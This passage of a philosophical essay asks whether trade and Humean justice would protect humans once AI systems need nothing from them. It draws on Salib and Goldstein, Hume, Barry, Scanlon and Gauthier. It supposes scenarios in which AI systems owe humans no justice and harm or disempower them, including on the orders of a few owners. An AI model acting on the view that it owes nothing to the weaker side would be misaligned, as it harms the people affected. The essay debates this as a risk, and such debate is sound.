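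For systems that already have goals, the main worry is that people may run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people can keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems become better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do £1,000 worth of drug design or £50 worth of bookkeeping in an hour, while a human bookkeeper does £20 worth of bookkeeping. Two and a half hours of her work would free the system for an hour of drug design, so it could pay her up to £400 an hour. That assumes the system's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for £5 an hour, it would pay her no more than £2 an hour, which is too little to live on.

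Trade might also support less cooperation than people need. Moehler describes a "minimal morality", based on prudence alone, for agents whose values differ so deeply that they might otherwise fight. *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) accepts his account but argues that such a morality would support very little cooperation, and that we have good reason to avoid falling back on it when we can. Salib and Goldstein regard private law rights as a foundation for legal duties that apply directly to AI systems, rather than as a complete solution.

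### When human beings are the weaker side

In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that justice existed because it was useful, and that it would not bind a side that had nothing to fear or gain from the other. He doubted that anyone would call it criminal to divide up bread by force in a famine. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) quotes in full a passage in which Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. We would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but justice would not restrain us. They would have no rights and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

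These creatures differ from hailstones and tractors because, as *Hume on Resentment* points out, they can obey, hand over what they have and resent their position. But they are neither parties to the conventions of justice nor beneficiaries of them. It is doubtful that the sentiment of humanity, which Hume describes as a preference for the well-being of others with no expectation of return, would protect them. Zagorac argues that we feel it much more widely than we act on it. We may be sorry for everyone who suffers and still act mostly for the people close to us.

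Hume was thinking of human beings as the stronger side. The philosopher Brian Barry observed that we could become the weaker side if we met a species with more advanced technology. He thought that, on Hume's account, justice would then lapse at once, even among human beings. That seems too strong, since people would still be roughly equal to one another and would have reason to keep their own rules, at least if the stronger species left them any property. But Hume's account does imply that the stronger species would owe us no justice. Nor would an AI system that needed nothing from us and could not be harmed by us, and Gauthier's bargain would not protect us either.

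We would have to rely on the machine's humanity. For Hume, humanity depends on sympathy, through which feelings pass from one thinking being to another, and a machine without feelings might have no sympathy. A burden-free machine would at least covet nothing, so it would not take things out of greed as Hume's masters do. It could still do terrible harm by mistake or on somebody's orders. If a few owners had machines to do all their work and guard all their property, they could have the same power over everyone else that Hume's masters have over weaker creatures, and unlike the machines, they would have plenty of desires.

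On Scanlon's theory, Rosa still has an objection to being killed when she becomes too weak to resist and has nothing left to sell. She has the same reason to want to live, and it counts against any principle that would let Sam or his robot kill her. This does not guarantee that either of them will listen. Gauthier hoped to give even a selfish person a reason to listen, but Sam loses that reason once he no longer needs her. If Rosa expects this, she should want his robot to take her objections seriously from the start, and ask for that while he still needs help with the apples.
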